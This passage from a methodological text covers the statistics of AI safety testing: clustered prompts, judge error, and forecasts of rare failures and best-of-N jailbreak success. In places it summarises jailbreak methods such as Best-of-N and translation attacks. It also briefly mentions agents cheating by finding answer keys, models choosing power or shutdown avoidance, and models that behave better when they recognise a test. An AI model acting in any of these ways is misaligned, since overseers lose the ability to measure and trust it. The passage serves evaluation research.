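Repeated runs of one prompt are a similar case. Model B from the previous section always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. If a tester picks one of its safe prompts and runs it ten thousand times, every run will be clean, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for that prompt, but the model's mean failure rate across prompts is 1%.

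The *intra-cluster correlation*, written $\rho$, is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same prompt. It equals the variance of the failure probabilities across prompts divided by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean failure rate. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure probability, as for model A, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does, as for model B.

For $N$ prompts drawn at random from a large population, with $m$ runs each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

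$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{Nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction is the variance for $Nm$ independent runs. The bracket, called the *design effect*, is larger than 1 because each run is correlated with the $m-1$ other runs of its prompt. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 100 prompts, 20 runs each and $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is $1+19\times0.5=10.5$, so the 2,000 runs estimate the score about as precisely as 190 independent runs would. The table shows other ways to allocate the runs at the same $\rho$.

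| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

No number of extra runs can make these 100 prompts worth more than $100/0.5=200$ independent runs.

All this assumes that the tester wants to know about prompts outside the test. If the tester only cares about the hundred prompts in it, for example a bank's hundred standard forms, the only uncertainty is the variation between runs. The 2,000 runs then give a score about as precise as 4,000 independent draws would, because running every form exactly 20 times removes the luck of which forms come up. So a tester has to say whether the margin of error applies only to the tested prompts or also to prompts outside the test.

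Published results often leave it unclear how certain a score is. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. For a count other than zero, an evaluator can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every failure rate that wouldn't make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For four prompts in 328, it runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been between four and twenty, an observed rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. The rate per response matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

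Different prompts can also be too alike. Authors often write a benchmark from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample size about 153. Using 153 in the rule of three raises the bound from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate, because the design effect corrects a variance and is not a count of runs. A model of the clustering itself, described below, gives about 1.2%, still twice the original bound.

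### More prompts or more runs per prompt

For estimating a mean failure rate over a population of prompts, a new prompt is always worth at least as much as another run of an old one. New prompts usually cost more, though, because somebody has to write and check them. If a prompt costs $C$ and a run costs $c$, the number of runs per prompt that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

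Suppose a prompt costs $10 to write and each run costs 10 cents, including judging. The best choice is then 10 runs per prompt if $\rho=0.5$ and 30 if $\rho=0.1$. The tester can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot test.

Other goals need more runs on each prompt. Estimating the any-of-k rate takes at least $k$ runs per prompt, and a developer who wants to find and fix bad prompts has to distinguish a 5% failure probability from a 0.5% one on a single prompt. A regulator worried about untested kinds of request should instead spend the money on new prompts.

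### When results vary more than chance predicts

The binomial distribution gives the number of failures in $m$ runs if every run has the same failure probability. Real results are often more spread out. The *beta-binomial* model allows for this by letting the failure probability itself vary. It first draws a probability for each prompt from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then draws the runs using that probability. The beta distribution has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, with mean $a/(a+b)$ and

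$$\rho=\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

With a mean failure rate of 5% and 20 runs per prompt, about 36% of prompts would show no failures if all prompts had the same failure probability. With $\rho=0.5$, the beta-binomial model predicts that 83% will show none and that nearly 4% will have a failure probability above one half. An evaluator who sees far more prompts without failures than the binomial model predicts, and a few that fail in most runs, has good reason to use the beta-binomial.

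Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* uses it to model the results of AI agents. The paper starts from a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and adds one parameter for the excess spread. The added parameter made the model fit much better on both AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Both benchmarks test ability, so the results don't show how large the excess is for safety failures. But they suggest that a league table can rank agents correctly and still overstate the certainty that one agent is better than the next.

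### Updating the estimate after each run

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, also use beta distributions, but to describe what the evaluator knows about each prompt. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a prior distribution, Beta($\alpha,\beta$), for the probability $\theta$ that the model refuses the prompt. After $r$ refusals in $n$ runs, the updated or posterior distribution is

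$$\text{Beta}(\alpha+r,\ \beta+n-r)$$

The evaluator can use this distribution to find the probability that $\theta$ exceeds a standard such as 95%. The choice of prior matters when there are few runs. For harmful prompts, Longjohn and colleagues used Beta(0.5, 0.5), a prior that puts most weight on refusal probabilities near 0 or 1. After ten refusals in ten runs, this prior gives about a 70% chance that $\theta$ is above 95%, while a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 43%. After fifty refusals in fifty runs, the two priors give 98% and 93%.

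Longjohn and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 harmful prompts. Under greedy decoding it refused 98. With 50 sampled replies per prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94. They attribute the gap of four to weakness that greedy decoding had hidden, but some of it probably comes from limited data. Even if 98 prompts had drawn 50 refusals each, the method would give each a 2% chance of having a refusal probability below 95%, so the expected number above 95% would be only about 96.

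In another test, a judge model compared replies from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 80 conversational prompts. With up to 50 replies per prompt, the 95% interval for GPT-4o mini's win rate was 51% to 53%. This interval applies only to those 80 prompts. For conversational prompts in general, if $\rho=0.5$, the 4,000 comparisons would give about as much information as 157 independent ones, and the interval would be about ±8 percentage points.

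Longjohn and colleagues also use the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. Suppose the evaluator wants to count the prompts that meet a standard. For each prompt, let $\gamma$ be the current probability that it falls short. The uncertainty in the count is the sum of $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ over the prompts, so a prompt adds the most at $\gamma=0.5$ and almost nothing when its status is nearly certain. The program calculates how much one more run of each prompt is expected to reduce the sum, then runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction. For the value of $\theta$ in this calculation, one version uses the average of the posterior distribution, and another, called Thompson sampling, draws a value from it at random.

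In the preference test, both versions reduced the uncertainty faster than cycling through the prompts in order. Their estimates were fairly stable after an average of 35 runs per prompt, while the estimate from simple cycling was still changing after 50. Neither version had a significant advantage in the refusal test. Nearly all the prompts led to refusals nearly every time, so the program had few doubtful cases to focus on. Many safety tests of well-trained models will also have few doubtful cases, so the method will probably save the most runs on borderline requests.

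Sequential testing runs doubtful prompts more often, so the share of failures over all runs no longer estimates the mean failure rate. The evaluator has to estimate each prompt's failure rate separately and then average them. The stopping rule also matters. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, but a tester who starts again after every failed attempt has a 64% chance of a clean result within twenty attempts. Kaur recommends that evaluators register the sampling plan and the decision rule before they begin.

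### Ninety prompts and nine thousand outputs

Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing puts repeated runs at the centre of a safety test. The name comes from engineering, where testers expose electronics to heat and vibration so that faults show up sooner. For *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Keita Broadwater took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH, a public safety benchmark, making 90 in all. Four models answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, for 9,000 outputs per model, and fewer times at higher temperatures. (A shorter write-up, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), gives about 225 prompts, but 18 times five is 90.)

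A judge model, GPT-4o mini, gave each output one label, such as harmful, gibberish or "non-refusal". The "non-refusal" label covers replies that hedge, deflect or reframe a harmful request without clearly refusing it. Broadwater then compared two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
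|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful replies and non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful replies, non-refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse than GPT-OSS under all three, but the size of the gap varies. Most of Gemma's failures were non-refusals, while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. A test that counted only gibberish would rank Gemma as better, with almost none against 6.1% for GPT-OSS. A bank that wants a coherent answer every time and a regulator worried about weapons could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same 9,000 outputs.

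The figure of 9,000 runs also makes the results look more precise than they are. If the runs were independent, Gemma's 19.5% would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. With $\rho=0.5$, the 9,000 runs are equivalent to only about 178 independent ones, and the margin is nearly 6 points. Repeated runs at temperature 0 tend to be very similar, so the true $\rho$ may well be higher. Broadwater acknowledges that margins that assume independence would be too narrow if outputs are correlated. For the comparison across temperatures, the paper calculates its margins by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for the correlation.

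Broadwater reports that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. The design effect explains why, since with $\rho=0.5$, 20 runs per prompt give about 95% of the information that unlimited runs of the same prompts would. However, the estimates settle on the failure rate for these 90 prompts, and another 90 might have a different rate.

The paper's main conclusion is that ordinary shallow tests hide differences between models. With three runs per prompt, Gemma had a safety score of 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989. Scoring the labels from the 9,000 outputs on the same scale, with half a point for a non-refusal, gives Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. An average over three runs has the same expected value as an average over a hundred, and chance is unlikely to explain Gemma's drop of about 0.1 on the same prompts at the same temperature. Something other than the number of runs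 probably changed, perhaps the judging. Extra runs certainly reduce the number of prompts with a perfect record, as happened with all four models.

Repeated runs are cheap for small models and short replies. Broadwater estimates that, under those conditions, 50 runs of 225 prompts would cost about 95 cents per model, including the judge.

The scoring rule can affect a score far more than sampling error does. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 different tasks, once each. It completes 300 honestly, fails at 300 and cheats on the other 400, for example by finding the answer key. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The sampling error on each figure is at most about 4 percentage points either way. More runs wouldn't narrow the 40-point gap between the lowest and highest figures, because it comes from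 how the evaluator counts cheating.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Even with an agreed definition, the judge will sometimes apply it wrongly. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of safe replies that the judge flags, and $s$ the detection rate, the share of unsafe replies that it flags. If the true failure rate is $p$, the share of all replies that the judge flags is

$$q=sp+f(1-p)$$

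Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give this relation for tests with hostile prompts. Solving it for $p$ gives a correction:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If the judge flags 6% of replies, raises false alarms on 2% of safe ones and detects 90% of unsafe ones, the corrected failure rate is $0.04/0.88$, or about 4.5%.

The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose the judge flags 1.5% of replies and detects 90% of unsafe ones. Of 200 replies that people found safe, the judge flagged two, so the best estimate of $f$ is 1% and the corrected failure rate is 0.6%. But two in 200 is compatible with false-alarm rates from about 0.1% to 3.6%. At the low end, nearly all the flags are correct and the failure rate is 1.5%. At any $f$ above 1.5%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which shows only that false alarms could account for every flag.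 The correction is also unreliable when $s$ is close to $f$, because the judge then flags safe and unsafe replies about equally often, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies small errors.

The values of $f$ and $s$ can also change from one attack or model to the next, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A really succeeds 30% of the time and attack B 20%. If the judge detects 60% of A's successes and wrongly counts 5% of its failures as successes, A's measured rate is 21.5%. If those figures are 90% and 15% for B, its measured rate is 30%. B then appears stronger than A, and applying the same correction to both can't restore the order.

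The formula for single runs also gives wrong results on any-of-k rates. As the previous section showed, a judge with 1% false alarms gives a perfectly safe model an any-of-100 rate of 63%. With a detection rate of 90%, the formula raises that figure to 70%, though the true rate is zero. The evaluator has to use the false-alarm rate for the whole set of attempts, $1-(1-f)^{100}$, which is correct only if the errors are independent. If the judge always misreads the model's refusals on one prompt in a hundred and never misreads the others, the any-of-100 rate is 1%. Checking the judge on single replies can't distinguish these cases, so Nguyen and colleagues advise checking the complete procedure, including how it selects and combines replies.

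### How reliable the judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with people on the outputs of hostile tests. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, four open models and five attack methods, and ran the outputs through a judge model trained for the StrongREJECT test. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged outputs, counting a reply as harmful if it complied at least partly, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the outside labellers on 95% of verdicts.

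The people judged only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The figure depends heavily on the mix of attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the spelling, which gives a judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. Another uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts, so it can end up producing text that the judge flags but that wouldn't help a criminal.

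The researchers also tried four other judges on a set of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless, and found them on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. But one judge had already labelled every output in the set harmful, so the harmless half consisted entirely of that judge's false alarms. On ordinary outputs, most of which are plain refusals, the same four judges would surely do much better. The study shows that high agreement with people on a standard test set does not guarantee accuracy on the strange text that attacks produce.

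Because people labelled only flagged outputs, the study can't provide the $f$ and $s$ that the correction needs. It does provide the judge's *precision*, the share of flags that are right, and the researchers multiply reported attack success rates by this figure. This removes false alarms but leaves out harmful replies that the judge missed, so the result is a low estimate of the true rate. The researchers also published a set of requests that judges handle more consistently. Using this set would make scores more reliable but might leave out subtle harms such as propaganda, which the researchers expect to be harder to judge than explicit violence.

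Nguyen and colleagues show how far apart judges can be on the same test. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times each without any attack. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% when a reply counted as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a larger model following StrongREJECT's instructions. An informal hand reading gave about 42%. It agreed well with the larger model, but one reader's judgement is weak evidence for choosing between judges. With only 50 requests, the 50% figure also has an interval from about 36% to 64% as an estimate for harmful requests in general.

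The two scores differed most for attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translate the reply back. The success rate was 96% when scored with the list of refusal phrases and 2.7% when scored by the larger model. In 31 of its 50 final replies, one of the target models had only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help with the request.

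A judge can also give different verdicts on identical replies, as Larsen's did. Setting the judge's temperature to zero made its verdicts repeatable in tests by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), but repeatable verdicts can still be wrong.

A tester who can get some human labels should therefore check unflagged replies as well as flagged ones. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 replies and people confirm that 60 of them are harmful. The failure rate is then at least 0.6%. People also read 300 of the 9,900 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged replies, or about 99, could still be harmful, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.6%.

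## Forecasting deployment failures from a small test

Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a service that handles ten billion prompts would receive about a hundred of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this example to explain why a test with no failures can precede a serious failure. Most safety tests are far smaller, with hundreds or thousands of prompts, so even with zero failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is much too loose for a service of that size.

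Forecasting methods use more information from each prompt than whether the model refused. Two prompts that both drew a refusal may have failure probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion. The spread of these probabilities gives some indication of what a larger sample would contain.

Deployment can involve more prompts than a test, or more attempts at the same prompts. A forecast for more prompts depends on the prompts most likely to produce a failure, while a forecast for very many attempts depends mainly on the prompts least likely to produce one, because the others will already have done so.

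### Extending a line through the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, developed a method for larger numbers of prompts. The tester first estimates the failure probability $p$ of every prompt in the test and converts it into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. A failure probability of one in a million gives −2.63, one in ten thousand gives −2.22, and one half gives 0.37.

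The tester then ranks the scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in a thousand should score as high as the top one, two in a thousand as high as the runner-up, and so on. The share of prompts that score above $\psi$ is the survival probability, $S(\psi)$. For the ten highest scores, the tester fits a straight line to its logarithm:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line. To forecast for $n$ prompts, the tester extends the line to the point where $S=1/n$, reads off the score and converts it back into a failure probability.

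Suppose the line gives a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ for the prompt that ranks one in a hundred and $10^{-4}$ for the one that ranks one in a thousand. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and on a line of this kind it falls to two thirds of its previous value with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecasts are $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for one prompt in ten thousand and 1.7% for one in a hundred thousand. The second logarithm keeps the forecasts below 100%, whereas a line through $\log p$ itself would have reached 100% for one in a hundred thousand and an impossible 10,000% for one in a million.

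Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, $\log S$ becomes a straight line at high enough scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by a loose analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so its justification depends on how well it fits. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the top ten of a thousand scores are high enough for the line to be straight.

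### Three things to forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities.

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability among the $n$ prompts in use. The forecast is the point on the line where $S=1/n$.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a limit, such as 50%. The tester finds the limit on the line and reads off $S$.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when each of the $n$ prompts runs once, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. A program draws $n$ failure probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary prompts and the line for rarer ones, and puts them into this formula.

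The line in the example gives these forecasts:

| Prompts in use | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 73% |

With a limit of 5%, the behaviour frequency is about one prompt in 590,000. A developer who looked only for prompts that fail regularly would find almost none, yet a million prompts would probably produce a failure. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high failure probability.

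### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked the forecasts against much larger sets from the same pool.

Measuring a failure probability of one in a million by repeated runs would take millions of runs per prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence per topic and multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each token in it, which takes a single calculation. But a model can express the same harmful content in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the probability of a harmful answer. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one key word, given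 the words before it.

They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
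| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was clearly better, but an average error of 1.7 still means its forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. For worst-query risk, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these misses would matter little in practice because the probabilities were tiny. Confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion is an error of a factor of 1,000, but it seldom changes a decision. The average absolute error stayed below 0.02 in every setting.

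The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Its average error fell by about 0.7 when the test used 1,000 prompts instead of 100.

A good part of the remaining error comes from chance in which prompts are chosen for the test. When Jones and colleagues averaged forecasts of behaviour frequency from many test sets, the error fell from 0.8 to 0.4. A tester with only one set of prompts can't average forecasts this way, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts to later work.

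A smaller experiment was closer to an ordinary safety test. Jones and colleagues sampled 100, and sometimes 500, replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted a reply as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when using the highest failure probability in the test as the forecast. In cases where no test prompt failed more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. This detection rate doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms. The forecasts were also easier because the larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts.

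Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions that offered it more power or a way to avoid being switched off. The failure probability was the chance that it picked the misaligned answer. On single questions, the method's average error in forecasting the highest failure probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. When they averaged the answers over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's choice between two listed answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

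### What the highest scores can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the worst-query forecast on prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and defined a failure as a reply that begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the failure probability of the worst of 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

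They explain such errors by splitting the gap between the forecast and the actual highest score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G$$

$T$ is noise from random sampling. With the usual way of ranking ten scores, it makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which fits the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues reported. $C$ comes from curvature in the true relation. The forecast is too low if scores climb faster than the line and too high if they climb more slowly. $G$ appears when the larger set contains a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it can only make the forecast too low.

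A forecast can be far too low if the test misses a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in ten thousand is in a language that the model's safety training neglected, and such prompts fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it does contain none, the tester might fit the line from the earlier example and forecast a worst-query risk of 6.5% for a million prompts. Those million prompts would include about a hundred in the neglected language and produce about fifty failures. No line fitted to the test scores could predict this, because none of the scores came from prompts in that language.

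This may explain why the method did better in its first trial. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts on a topic from the same instructions, so the prompts were probably more alike than those of real users. Their results show that the line can work when the test contains every important kind of prompt. The WildChat results suggest that natural prompts often include important kinds that the test misses, or have a curved tail.

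Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error on new sets of toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

This approach is risky because a forecast can be accurate even when the model is dangerous. In an exercise where a model had to keep a password secret, training without safeguards cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore add constraints that discourage riskier behaviour, and they recommend checking the result with measures not used in training. Their largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, so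 it is still unknown whether the method works on the biggest systems.

### More attempts at the same prompts

For a determined attacker, the relevant forecast is the any-of-$k$ rate at a $k$ much larger than the number of runs in the test. The subset formula can't give this forecast because it needs at least $k$ runs per prompt. The shortcut of treating each prompt's observed failure rate as exact usually gives a forecast that is far too low.

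Other researchers had extended a straight line through the logarithms of the rates for small $k$. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often fails. The rates for different $k$ come from the same runs, so they share chance errors, and the fitted line can even pass 100%. A small test can also show a trend that doesn't last. Suppose the share of prompts without a failure after $k$ attempts is $0.9k^{-1}+0.1k^{-0.1}$. It falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten, and at that pace only 0.5% of prompts would be left after a thousand. The true figure is 5%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and makes up almost all of the total by then.

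Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta-binomial model from the last section to the number of failures on each prompt, then calculate the any-of-$k$ rate from the fitted distribution. They tested this method on maths problems, programming problems and AdvBench's harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each item. Its forecasts came closest to the true rates across the models and datasets.

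Kazdan and colleagues also allocate the runs differently, giving each new run to a prompt with the fewest failures so far. At large $k$, a prompt that fails 25% of the time and one that fails 75% of the time both count as certain failures, so telling them apart doesn't improve the forecast, which depends on whether the most resistant prompts fail once in a thousand runs or once in a million. In simulations, this allocation helped most when there were a few very resistant prompts among many easy ones. On the real datasets, they couldn't clearly separate its benefit from that of the better model.

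Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the same model but derive a simpler formula, which they call SABER. They write ASR@$N$ for the any-of-$N$ rate and $\alpha$ for the first parameter of the Beta distribution, called $a$ in the last section. If failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the share of prompts that survive $N$ attempts is approximately a constant times $N^{-\alpha}$ when $N$ is large. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived this power law. Dividing the share after $N$ attempts by the share after $n$ attempts removes the constant and gives

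$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 40% of prompts fail at least once in 100 attempts, and the beta-binomial fit gives $\alpha=0.4$. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the share of prompts with no failures by $(100/1000)^{0.4}$, or about 0.40. That share would fall from 60% to 24%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is 76%. If $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecast would range from 70% to 81%.

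The formula can also be turned round to find how many attempts an attacker needs. The table keeps ASR@100 at 40% and varies $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | ASR@1000 | Attempts needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | about 25 million |
| 0.4 | 76% | about 50,000 |
| 0.8 | 90% | about 2,200 |

A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ makes the risk grow rapidly, which is inconsistent with their own formula.

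### How well SABER predicts

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They used two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, with three attack methods and two judges, for twelve combinations in all. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then forecast ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request.

SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that treats observed failure rates as exact. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve individual errors. The baseline was weak because it was already known to underestimate. The study doesn't compare SABER with the full beta-binomial forecast of Kazdan and colleagues, so it doesn't show how much the simpler formula adds.

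Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, so they understated the risk. The worst was 82.5% for a true rate of 88.6%. The test included no well-defended system. All the true rates were between 72% and 100%, and half were above 97%, where a forecast has little room for error. An error of 1.66 points would be much less impressive if the true rate were 3%. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models because of cost, so accuracy on those models is unknown.

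The choice of judge affected the results more than the forecasting error did. For the same model and attack method, the true ASR@1000 differed between the two judges by about 4 points on average and by nearly 10 in one case. If a judge's false alarms are counted in the measured rate, an accurate forecast of that rate will include them too.

A Beta distribution also doesn't always fit. It passed the statistical checks in nine of the twelve combinations, and Feng and colleagues link the poorer fits to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. In its basic form, the model also implies that every request will eventually succeed, so ASR@$N$ must approach 100% as $N$ grows.

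Some prompts may never fail, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that allows for a share of these unbreakable prompts. If half the prompts in the worked example were unbreakable, an ASR@100 of 40% would mean that 80% of the breakable ones had failed. With $\alpha=0.4$ for the breakable prompts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be 46% instead of 76%. After a hundred clean runs, a tester can't tell whether a prompt is unbreakable or fails once in ten thousand runs, so the choice between the two forecasts may depend more on knowledge of the filter than on the test results.

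### Rankings that reverse

The any-of-$k$ rate grows at different speeds for different attack methods, so the method that is more dangerous at one attempt may be less so at a hundred. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal between two methods, here called P and Q, used against GPT-4.1 mini. Their fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for P and 15% for Q. Q had overtaken P by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for P.

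Method P worked often on some requests and hardly ever on others ($\alpha=0.16$), while Q had a modest chance on more of them ($\alpha=0.37$). P resembles model B from the section on scores, and Q resembles model A. P is the more urgent threat if the operator blocks accounts after three attempts. If attackers can automate thousands of attempts, Q is the greater threat, and a defence designed mainly against P would focus on the wrong method. The ranking of two target models can also reverse as attempts increase, so results from single attempts are a poor guide to which model would resist a persistent attacker for longer.

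### When use differs from the test

All these forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Feng and colleagues found that SABER's error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points when they fitted it to 80 of the 159 requests, and to 2.9 with 40. However, they drew these subsets from one collection, and they warn that the fitted parameters describe the chosen requests and may change with a different set.

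*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* includes a similar test on 7,725 prompts (309 requests with 25 paraphrases each). The researchers used 30% of the prompts to forecast the chance that at least one of the other 70% would have a failure probability above a given threshold, and the forecasts were close. This is much easier than forecasting for a deployed system. The second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and unless the researchers kept all paraphrases of a request together, most requests would have appeared in both groups.

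Schwarzer and Niekum tested a real change of distribution in the password exercise. When they fitted the line to the mildest kind of prompt and forecast for the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. They suggest building the test from past traffic or a small public trial, but note that users may find new applications as a model's abilities grow. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would break the assumption even if the prompts in the test and in deployment were identical.

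The any-of-$k$ forecasts also require independent attempts with a fixed failure probability. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier replies. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success and improves it by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, compared with less than 10% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 0.1%. The attacker's success would depend on how fast they learn, which a test with fixed prompts doesn't measure. Blocking or rate limits would make the forecast too high.

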